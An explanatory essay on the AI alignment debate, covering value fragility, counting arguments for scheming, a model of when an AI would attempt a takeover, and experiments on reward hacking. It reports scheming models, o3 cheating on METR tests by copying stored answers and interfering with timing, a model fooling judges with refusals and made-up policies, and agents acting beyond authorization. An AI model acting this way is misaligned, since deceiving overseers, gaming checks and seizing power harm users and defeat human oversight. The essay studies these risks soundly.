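According to Kokotajlo, Barnett had the middle row in mind. An agent in that row could behave well for years, read about the harmful text in a research paper, and then start producing it. Turner and Baker described this problem in grader optimizers. An agent in the bottom row doesn't have this problem, but it already has the values its developers wanted. The judge was useful during its training, and the judge's remaining errors no longer matter much.

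Yudkowsky made a related objection in a later discussion of the wishes essay. Programmers can't connect an abstract function to an AI, because the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that investigates what controls the button will find that drugging the person works, and so does building a robot to take the button away. The same problem appears in his story, where the Outcome Pump comes with an Emergency Regret Button. Its makers have set the pump to avoid almost any future in which the user presses the button. After the explosion the son reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. The button registered whether he pressed it, not whether he had regrets, so a future in which he was dead scored very well.

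GPT-4 would be a much better measure than the button, because it would give a low score to an accurate description of the son under a burning beam. But somebody or something has to supply the description, and an optimizer that could influence the description might leave out the beam. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised a similar worry that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference. Another participant was more optimistic and doubted that human values lose much when people put them into words.

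How good the judge has to be therefore depends on what the rest of the system does with its scores. A judge with average human judgment is probably good enough to choose between three plans written by ordinary employees, and it is a large improvement on measuring the distance from a burning building. If an agent searches millions of strange plans for the one the judge scores highest, average judgment is a much weaker safeguard because of the optimizer's curse. Barnett accepted something close to this. He thought that optimizing a human-level specification to the extreme might produce strange failures, and that supervising systems more capable than their supervisors was a separate, unsolved problem. He hoped that millions of well-behaved human-level AIs would help solve it.

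Barnett also asked why MIRI demanded so much more of a machine than of a person. Yudkowsky has said that he would rather enhance human intelligence than build a superintelligence from scratch, yet enhanced people would start with ordinary moral judgment. A commenter replied that he wasn't sure such people would be safe, since a good neighbour may make a bad ruler of the world. But he said they would at least start with moral habits that might develop along with their powers. A decent person's moral judgment also already guides what they do, and they can reconsider it when it gives a strange result. In Barnett's design, one system makes the moral judgments and another pursues ambitious goals, and the second may have no reason to correct the first.

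A year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett agreed with a reader who had called the post important but badly executed, and he made a somewhat different claim. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue rigidly to its logical extreme. He argued that this worry was misguided as a description of today's language models, which usually carry out instructions as their users intend.

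The newer claim is about how the whole system behaves, so it avoids the argument about whether a judge is robust enough to maximize. It is also stronger evidence against the picture of the literal-minded genie, since GPT-4 knows that users want a rescue without an explosion and generally acts on that knowledge. Some of MIRI's defenders accepted this. One agreed that current models do care about our preferences in some sense, but he thought the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly, so that they go on caring in new situations and under much stronger optimization. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users can't trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters.

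## Whether the worry about motivation needs a maximizer

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied to Barnett that their main worry was motivation. If so, a machine's ability to judge outcomes, which was central to Barnett's argument, doesn't remove the worry. It is also harder to dismiss on the grounds that nobody will build a perfect maximizer, because an agent can have the wrong motives without searching for the best way to act on them.

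### The argument in four premises

The motivation argument can be laid out as follows:

1. Training adjusts a system according to what it does, not why it does it.
2. Many different motives would produce the same behaviour in training.
3. A powerful system that comes out of such training will probably have motives its developers didn't intend.
4. If it acts on those motives, the result will be disastrous.

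Suppose a shop takes on three assistants for a trial month, and all three hand in every lost wallet they find. One is honest, one wants the manager's approval, and one has noticed the security camera. Their records are identical, so the manager has no reason to prefer the honest one. This could happen even if none of them were a maximizer, and the manager would know just as little about their motives if all three acted purely out of habit.

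The claim that a powerful system will probably have unintended motives doesn't depend on a maximizer either, because it concerns what training produces, not how the finished system chooses. But the claim doesn't follow just because many motives fit the same behaviour. Shop assistants could have many motives for handing in lost wallets, yet most who do so may simply be honest. The claim also needs an argument that training tends to produce unintended motives, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

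Whether the result would be disastrous depends on how far the motives are from the right ones. If a system cares only about paperclips, even fairly mild optimization will produce little that people value. If its motives are almost right, the claim that disaster follows is value fragility again, and the strength of the optimization matters. So defenders who say that the problem is motivation still rely on fragility unless they also hold that the motives would be badly wrong.

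Carlsmith also argues that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a superintelligent system could pursue almost any goal, does not justify pessimism by itself. A gun can also be pointed at almost anything, yet people manage to aim guns. Pessimism requires a further assumption, either that developers are very bad at aiming or that the acceptable targets are very small. Carlsmith thinks many people assume something like value fragility here, often without noticing.

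### Does reality correct bad motives?

Bensinger's main reason for expecting unintended motives is that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, her bridge will sag even if nobody checks her work. But a skilled engineer can build bridges that stand for a century while caring only about her bonus.

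Bensinger adds that abilities tend to come together. A flaw in reasoning that stops an AI from understanding psychology will probably also make it worse at economics and astrophysics, so pressure to improve at one subject helps with the others. Caring about human welfare doesn't come with these abilities, since a system can predict the movements of stars just as well without it.

The same contrast supports Yudkowsky's point that complicated values are harder to instil. To give an AI an accurate picture of the world economy, developers can teach it to reason well, supply some basic knowledge, and let it work out the rest. But good reasoning won't lead it to value one particular state of the economy, so they have to instil the whole preference.

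A critic in the same discussion replied that in machine learning, the correction comes from the training score, and developers decide what the score covers. If half of the training examples test a system's conduct, bad conduct lowers its score as much as bad predictions do. The critic also expected the corrections to become finer as the system improved. A system that learned never to lie would next be penalized for refusing to lie to Nazis, much as a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk.

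Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, though its developers want it to fill the universe with diamonds. If it believes that making diamonds now will help it calculate more digits later, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds, it will make them, and there will be nothing for training to correct. He also denied that partial success builds on itself, since an AI that has come to like carbon atoms is under no extra pressure to acquire the rest of the goal. And developers can't penalize an AI for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

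The critic is right about conduct. Training can penalize a cruel answer as directly as a wrong sum, and the algorithm that adjusts the network treats both penalties alike. But someone has to notice the cruelty before training can penalize it. Training can check a network's next-word prediction against the actual text, but people who rate its honesty can be fooled. Suppose a model tells 10,000 lies during training and the raters catch 95% of them. The other 500 may earn a reward, and they will mostly be the lies that are hardest to detect, so training could teach the model to lie convincingly.

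The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is clearer once training ends. If an AI has a false belief about chemistry, the reactions it runs will keep failing until it changes its mind, but if it wants digits of pi, its experience gives it no reason to want anything else.

None of this requires a perfect maximizer. A model could acquire a habit of telling undetectable lies without having any goal. The AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi needs much more, including a lasting goal and enough understanding of its training to plan around it, but it doesn't need to compare every possible plan. Job applicants often hide their real motives from employers after considering perhaps two or three answers.

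### Counting the possible motives

Another reason to expect unintended motives is that there are so many of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. For example, only a tiny fraction of the many goals a superintelligent AI could end up with are compatible with human survival.

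Carlsmith examined a more specific version in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training while planning to gain power later. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would behave well to protect its chance of pursuing that goal. So there are, in a sense, more ways to be a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator on shard theory, attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same logic would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. In an experiment they cite, a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the training data get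 almost every other problem wrong, and one drawn at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right.

Networks that do well on their training data but badly on new examples do exist. Other researchers deliberately trained some, which had nearly perfect scores in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. These networks were often close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So training is much more likely to find some solutions than others, and counting solutions is a poor way to predict which one it will find.

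Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, the chance of rolling a six is one in six if we count the faces of the die, but one in two if we count only "six" and "not six".

They also doubt that an AI has an inner goal that could have been swapped for another. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This system takes an argmax over its N plans. They expect that raising N, even without limit, would lead it to plans that merely look very safe to the second network, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but wouldn't make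 it blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

This example shows strong search without ambition. The patients still don't get their operations, so the flawed objective does harm, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the system doesn't try to take over the hospital. However, this result depends on how little the second network can predict. It was trained on old plans and their legal consequences, and it scores the features that separated safe plans from risky ones. A network that could predict the effects of any plan, including blackmail, might give blackmail a very good score.

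Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In a reply to critics, Belrose said that their argument against inner goals was only a fallback. If the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever we think about goals.

### What the critics of the critique said

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had himself used counting arguments, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that could produce a behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. A simple rule takes up little of a program and the rest can contain anything, so many different programs can implement it.

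For instance, suppose programs are 100 bits long. If a rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ programs add correctly. If memorizing the training problems and answering the rest at random takes 90 bits, each way of doing so has only 2¹⁰ programs. Even a billion such ways would add up to only about 2⁴⁰ programs, so the programs that add correctly would still outnumber them by about a trillion to one. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

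That answers the parody of the counting argument, but it also changes the argument. The probability of a motive now depends on how simple it is, or more generally on how readily training produces it. Most possible motives could therefore be bad even if training nearly always produced good ones. One reader gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

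Byrnes thinks that the simplicity and counting arguments are equivalent, and that both still favour unintended motives. A program that takes its goal from whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and its goal could be anything. He adds that the argument applies to AIs already capable of planning and deception, for which almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training. He accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

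Carlsmith defends a looser version, which he calls "hazy". He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He thinks it was reasonable to worry about memorization before anyone had seen how networks behave, and that the reassuring evidence about memorization doesn't settle the question of scheming. Belrose and Pope object that this is still indifference reasoning, applied to a set of "ways" that nobody has defined.

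Their own optimism also has a weak point. They write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize as humans want, because otherwise deep learning wouldn't be economically useful. A critic answered that the bias has nothing to do with what humans want. When a network generalizes badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, add it, and train again. This works well if they can see the failure and survive it, but a schemer wouldn't show them the failure, and one that had already taken control wouldn't let them train again.

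Turner agrees with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary pretraining followed by training on human ratings will produce schemers. But he explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous agents. This exception is large because developers now train many of their models to carry out long tasks on their own.

If training favours simple generalizations of whatever it rewards, the most likely unintended motives are similar to the intended ones. A model might care about approval instead of welfare, for example. Such a motive is much easier to believe in than a passion for digits of pi, but showing that it would be disastrous requires some version of value fragility. A passion for pi would be disastrous even if value were not fragile, so supporters of the motivation argument have to defend either that unlikely-sounding motive or a doubtful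 claim about how much harm a more likely one would do.

### The 2025 book and its reviewers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have the more distant kind of motive. Barnett and colleagues summarize the book's thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because the preferences are very different, the argument doesn't depend on tiny errors being fatal. It doesn't require argmax either, only an AI that pursues its aims on a large enough scale to use up what people need to live.

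According to the book's online supplement, an AI would steer toward something other than what it was trained to steer toward because "there are many ways to perform well in training". This is close to the reasoning that Belrose and Pope criticized. A reader who raised the same objection asked why this reasoning wouldn't also rule out the things deep learning does well. For example, language models follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training, even though a model could fit the same training data in countless ways and not be able to do this.

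The book also relies on an analogy with evolution, which MIRI had illustrated with contraception. Natural selection favoured having descendants but gave people other desires. Belrose and Pope had argued that evolution never had to instil exactly the right inner goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had asked whether a frog is trying to catch flies or little black dots, since either goal would feed it equally well where the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope replied that the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, because evolution only had to produce animals that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

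A critic found this a remarkable thing to write when the average number of children per woman had fallen to 0.78 in Korea and 1.0 in China. People now live in conditions their ancestors never met, and the desires they inherited no longer lead to many descendants. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares on an important point, and these people are not perfect maximizers of anything. But the analogy applies less clearly to AI developers, who can look at what a system does, change its training, and try again much faster than evolution could. The fall in births also shows only that behaviour changed, not that such a change has to be catastrophic.

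Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's arguments aren't based on evidence and that its theory makes no predictions that data could refute. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier considers the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors don't fully explain.

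Her most important objection concerns how suddenly the danger appears. She first said the book depended on an extreme form of rapid self-improvement. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew that wording and defended the narrower claim that the story makes sense only if the first general AI is radically different from the systems before it.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a more sympathetic review, raises a similar problem. By the time anyone builds superintelligence, the world will probably have much more powerful AI than it has now. Researchers will also be used to AIs doing things nobody intended, with noticeably bad results. The book barely discusses this, and the reviewer thinks that is a big hole in its argument. Current models learn from a great deal of text about human values and seem fairly well aligned, and a reader who shares the authors' pessimism also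 wished the book had said more about this.

These objections bear on whether people could correct bad motives while mistakes are still recoverable, and have little to do with maximizers. The reviewers are right that the book needs an argument that such motives would stay hidden until it was too late. But gradual progress alone wouldn't refute that argument, since a system could become more capable slowly and still change its behaviour suddenly when it first had a good chance of success.

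### How similar values come apart

In a 2024 essay on value fragility and AI takeover, Carlsmith discusses the likelier motives, those close to what developers intended. He extends value fragility to any two agents whose values differ slightly, so that a future optimized very intensely for either agent's values would be worth little to the other. He defines an agent's values as what it would endorse after careful reflection, but he also offers a version of the claim that doesn't assume reflection, because an AI might optimize for goals it would have given up if it had thought longer.

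Carlsmith separates this from the question that arose with the two friends, whether agents who start out slightly different would agree after reflecting. We should expect to dislike a future designed by someone who now differs slightly from us only if we would still disagree after reflecting and values are also fragile.

Carlsmith gives some cases in which fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be perfectly satisfied by an agent that wants as many as possible. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. And if an agent has what he calls "niceness", meaning it gives even a little weight to how things go by somebody else's standards, its ideal future may be quite good for them too.

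Carlsmith also asks whether the optimization has to be extreme. It doesn't for an AI that wants to make paperclips, but that AI's values are far more than slightly different from people's. He prefers to imagine an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less obvious how hard this AI would have to optimize before it acted radically differently from an AI with the right concepts.

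Carlsmith's answer relies on the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which similar values may recommend similar actions among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. One of his examples compares people who want the highest total happiness with people who want the highest average. Suppose a school is choosing lunches for its 1,000 pupils. The total is always 1,000 times the average, so both views recommend the same lunch. Now suppose someone can decide how many people will exist. A world of 1,000 people with a happiness of 80 each has a total of 80,000, while a world of 100,000 people with a happiness of 1 each has a total of 100,000. Anyone who wants the highest total will choose the second world, even though its average is much lower.

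The odd concept of harmlessness could work in the same way. Suppose the AI counts something as harmful only if people would complain about it. This hardly matters while the AI answers questions about recipes and tax forms, because people usually complain when something hurts them. It would matter much more if the AI could influence what people complain about. The AI would only have to consider plans in which people are harmed but don't complain, and prefer them. It wouldn't have to find the single best way to stop complaints.

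Carlsmith concludes that some extremity of optimization is important for fragility between similar values, but that nobody knows how much, or for which differences. He also questions whether powerful AIs would optimize that hard. He considers the claim that nearly all sophisticated agents will end up maximizing a utility function a substantive hypothesis that we can't take for granted. The paperclip maximizer relies on further assumptions, such as that the AI always wants more resources, cares equally about the distant future, and values only one thing. He also isn't sure that people with superintelligent assistants would optimize their own future to the limit.

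### Before and after a takeover

Carlsmith distinguishes three places where fragility could enter the case for AI risk. The most natural is the value of the future after an AI has taken over. The conclusion that this future would be nearly worthless depends on fragility if the AI's values are only slightly wrong, but not if they are wildly wrong.

Fragility could also affect whether the AI tries to take over at all. Carlsmith lists five things that matter to its decision: how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much it values the world after a successful one, how much it objects to the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. If we set aside its objections to the steps, a simple model is that the AI attempts a takeover when

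p × T + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is its chance of success, T is the value it places on success, F the value it places on failure, and N the value it places on the best peaceful alternative.

When takeover is extremely easy, fragility hardly matters. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0, and a world under human control 0.99. If its chance of success is 99.9%, the attempt is worth 0.999, which is still more than leaving humans in control. With so many methods available, the AI could also choose one that it doesn't find objectionable. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning might apply even to a very virtuous superintelligence, unless it objected to taking power as such. Yudkowsky has described an ideal AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and optimizes the galaxies without accepting any human attempt to stop it. Carlsmith points out that this still sounds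 like a takeover, though a benevolent one.

When takeover is difficult, fragility can determine whether an AI would attempt it. This depends on how much the AI would dislike a future that people had optimized, whereas Yudkowsky's original argument was about how much people would dislike the AI's. If the AI's values differ slightly from ours and both sets of values are fragile, our ideal future could be nearly worthless to it, so it might accept a large risk of failure. The table applies the inequality to some invented cases, with failure worth 0 in each.

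| The AI's situation | Value without a takeover | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the human future almost worthless | 0.05 | 1 | over 5% |
| The same, but it would share power equally with nine other AIs whose results it considers worthless | 0.05 | 0.1 | over 50% |
| People promise it a fifth of all resources, and it always wants more | 0.24 | 1 | over 24% |
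| People promise it a small share, which gives it 99% of what it wants | 0.99 | 1 | over 99% |

The inequality compares expected values, so it treats the AI as a maximizer, but one that only has to choose between two options rather than search for the best of all possible futures. The model fits badly if the AI's values don't work like a utility function. An AI that refuses to break the law, whatever the benefit, wouldn't attempt an illegal takeover even if it would probably succeed. An AI that cares mostly about finishing today's task might not mind what people do with the galaxies later. Carlsmith thinks a mixture of such motives could keep an AI reasonably content, even if its few long-term goals were fragile.

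A human future might also be less objectionable to the AI if many people shaped it. Carlsmith notices that people often find fragility less worrying when power is divided, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this when nobody with power shares the agent's values. A universe divided among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is no better for us than one full of paperclips. A commenter suggested that dividing power could matter if the agents respected boundaries, each wanting the others to run their own part of the future. The AI would then get a part as well.

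The promises in the table are an example of what Carlsmith recommends. People could commit to sharing some power or resources with AIs, so that the AIs would find a peaceful future acceptable by their own standards. The AIs would have to believe the promises, and people would have to weigh what they would give up. This would help most with an AI that is easily satisfied and unsure whether a takeover would succeed. It would do much less to restrain an AI that was almost certain to succeed, because even a small gain over the peaceful future could then make a takeover worthwhile.

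## What trained models show about judging well and acting well

Carlsmith's model of a takeover decision takes an AI's motives as given, but experiments can partly show what training does to a system. Some experiments on language models test whether a judge's scores still track quality after another model has learned to raise them, which matters for Barnett's proposal to train an agent using a model's judgments. Others test whether a model that can tell what people want also does it. None of these systems compares every possible option, so the results also show how much harm a flawed objective can do without a perfect maximizer.

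### A reward model in place of people

Detecting when a reward model goes wrong requires knowing how good the answers really are, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90% of these choices to train smaller reward models as proxies for it. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

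The proxy's score went on rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R closely:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. According to the first formula, best-of-n loses everything it gained at four times the divergence where quality peaked. If quality peaked at 2 nats, it would return to its starting level at 8 nats. Reinforcement learning would lose its gains at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

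Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did. Penalizing divergence had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early.

The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxies' errors weren't just the independent, normally distributed noise assumed in the simplest regressional case of Goodhart's law. Either the errors followed a different distribution or another variant of the law also applied.

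Over-optimization can happen even without an explicit scoring function like the ones in these experiments. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in these methods. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' answers, and the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted the results.

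More data helps a proxy withstand optimization, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, followed the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, which compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They found that the attainable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Raising M from 1,000 to a million only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Their proof assumes that the values of different answers are independent, much as Marklund and colleagues' theorem does for outcomes. But the formula also explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments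 with real reward models.

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top-scoring one does no harm. By contrast, in one experiment the paper cites, rewording a prompt raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had merely copied the right vocabulary and was no more precise at finding defects.

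### Judges that follow a rubric

Developers now often use language models as judges, especially for tasks such as medical advice, where no automatic check exists. The judge receives a rubric, a list of criteria for the question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. A rubric for a question about headaches might include naming the warning signs of a stroke and explaining when to see a doctor. This comes close to the design Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed, since the judge can interpret a question and answer written in ordinary language.

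In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thousands of medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three leading models from different developers checked the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected.

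| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end |

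On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The later figures cover only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how heavily training came to rely on the judge's mistakes. The mistakes were ordinary, and the most common was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

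A better judge doesn't help with things the rubric leaves out. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance, so a rising score there doesn't prove that the answers were better overall.

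This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, which gave up whatever its proxy omitted, but the loss was much milder. Overall quality fell by about one point out of seven in medicine. In science it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one. The panel's members may also share blind spots with the judges they were checking. Mahmoud and colleagues were able to do only one training run for each setting.

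The drop in quality varies a great deal. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score fell 3 points, from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps. On scientific questions, it fell 21.5 points from its peak. To limit the decline, they ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion isn't always rewarded. Ignoring about half the criteria reduced the fall in science to 16.4 points and required no extra grading.

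Developers can also stop training when quality peaks, if they can tell when that is. The training judge's score doesn't show this, because it usually keeps rising after the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a second judge. They compare the probability the model gives the same answers with and without the rubric in its context. When this gap stops closing, the model has stopped learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

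Some flaws in a judge do no harm because the trained model never finds them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves or contain certain words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it didn't, possibly because it rarely produced the favoured style by chance. Wang and colleagues think it might have discovered these biases with much more training, which fits the arithmetic of rare errors and best-of-n.

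Training sometimes improved the model even when it exploited a bias in the judge. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge. With two of the planted biases, it scored 43.2 and 44.4, both slightly above its starting score. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, however, all three biases that the model exploited left it worse than before training.

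### A small model that fooled its judges

A judge might be harder to fool if it reasons before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used its scores to train smaller judges, some of which gave a score immediately while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

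The judges that scored immediately failed in the familiar way. Most models trained with them eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues found the reason when they read the answers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, a model with 8 billion parameters refused, made up a platform policy that prohibited writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the hundred examples they inspected. The gold judge continued to reward the strategy even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, also rewarded it and ranked the model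 above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing.

This comes closer to value fragility than the other experiments on judges. The refusal is almost useless to the person who wanted an essay, but judges that are usually sensible rate it near the top. Training compared eight sampled answers at a time and made the better-scoring ones more likely, and the model reached this extreme after about a thousand steps, without an exhaustive search. Barnett's readers were right that a machine can make far more judgments than a person on the telephone, but each judgment is also another chance for the model in training to find a mistake the judge makes.

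The experiment also shows the limits of testing judges on ordinary answers. On such answers, the best non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the smaller reasoning judge did, with scores of 88 and 86 out of 100. These similar scores did not predict how differently the models would behave after training. GPT-4's good sense about ordinary outcomes, which impressed Barnett, is similarly limited evidence.

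However, anybody reading one of these refusals would see the problem within seconds. The answers in all these experiments are pieces of text, and a bad one mostly wastes a reader's time. The optimization was also fairly weak. The longest best-of-n run in 2022 reached about 10 nats, whereas picking the best of the 10⁵⁰ plans that Turner and Baker imagined would take about 115 nats. So the experiments can't show what would happen if a system optimized the world as hard as the classical argument assumes. A stronger optimizer would find more of a judge's errors, but people might also have better judges by then. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that better judges help a lot, while Liu and colleagues' results show a small model defeating a much larger one.

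### Cheating with full knowledge

A model can correctly judge that an action goes against the user's intention and still take it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran on models including OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a program that ran as fast as possible and produced the right result, which the scoring system had already calculated for comparison. o3's program found and returned the stored copy, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

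In older cases of this kind, the system may not have known what people wanted. For example, an AI that exploited the scoring of the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented. Ignorance can't explain o3's behaviour on tasks like this one, although on some other tasks o3 consistently claimed that its cheating was what the user intended.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks. On RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one of these tasks it cheated in every run. METR thinks the difference may arise partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. On one task METR also tried adding instructions, such as not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way. These made almost no difference. When the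 prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who took its tests, though they could earn money for high scores.

These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system can predict and what it prefers. o3 could describe what the user wanted but often didn't act on that knowledge. The results don't show that o3 was maximizing anything, though. It received no reward for its scores on these tests, so METR attributes the cheating to something o3 learned when cheating was rewarded in training. o3 may also have seen the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome, and METR can't rule out that it would have acted differently if it had believed the stakes were real. It also seems to have cheated very rarely on HCAST, although METR's methods may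 have missed some cases.

METR considered this cheating relatively harmless because it was easy to notice. A year later, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. Later in 2026, developers disclosed incidents in which autonomous agents had gone well beyond what anyone had authorized. But starting a small rogue deployment is far easier than taking control of the future.

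### A narrow lesson that spreads

o3 cheated on tasks where cheating could raise its score. Other researchers have asked whether a bad habit stays within the kind of task that taught it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. As Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, summarize the result, the model went on to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in other subjects as well, in models without safety training, and in reasoning models during reinforcement learning.

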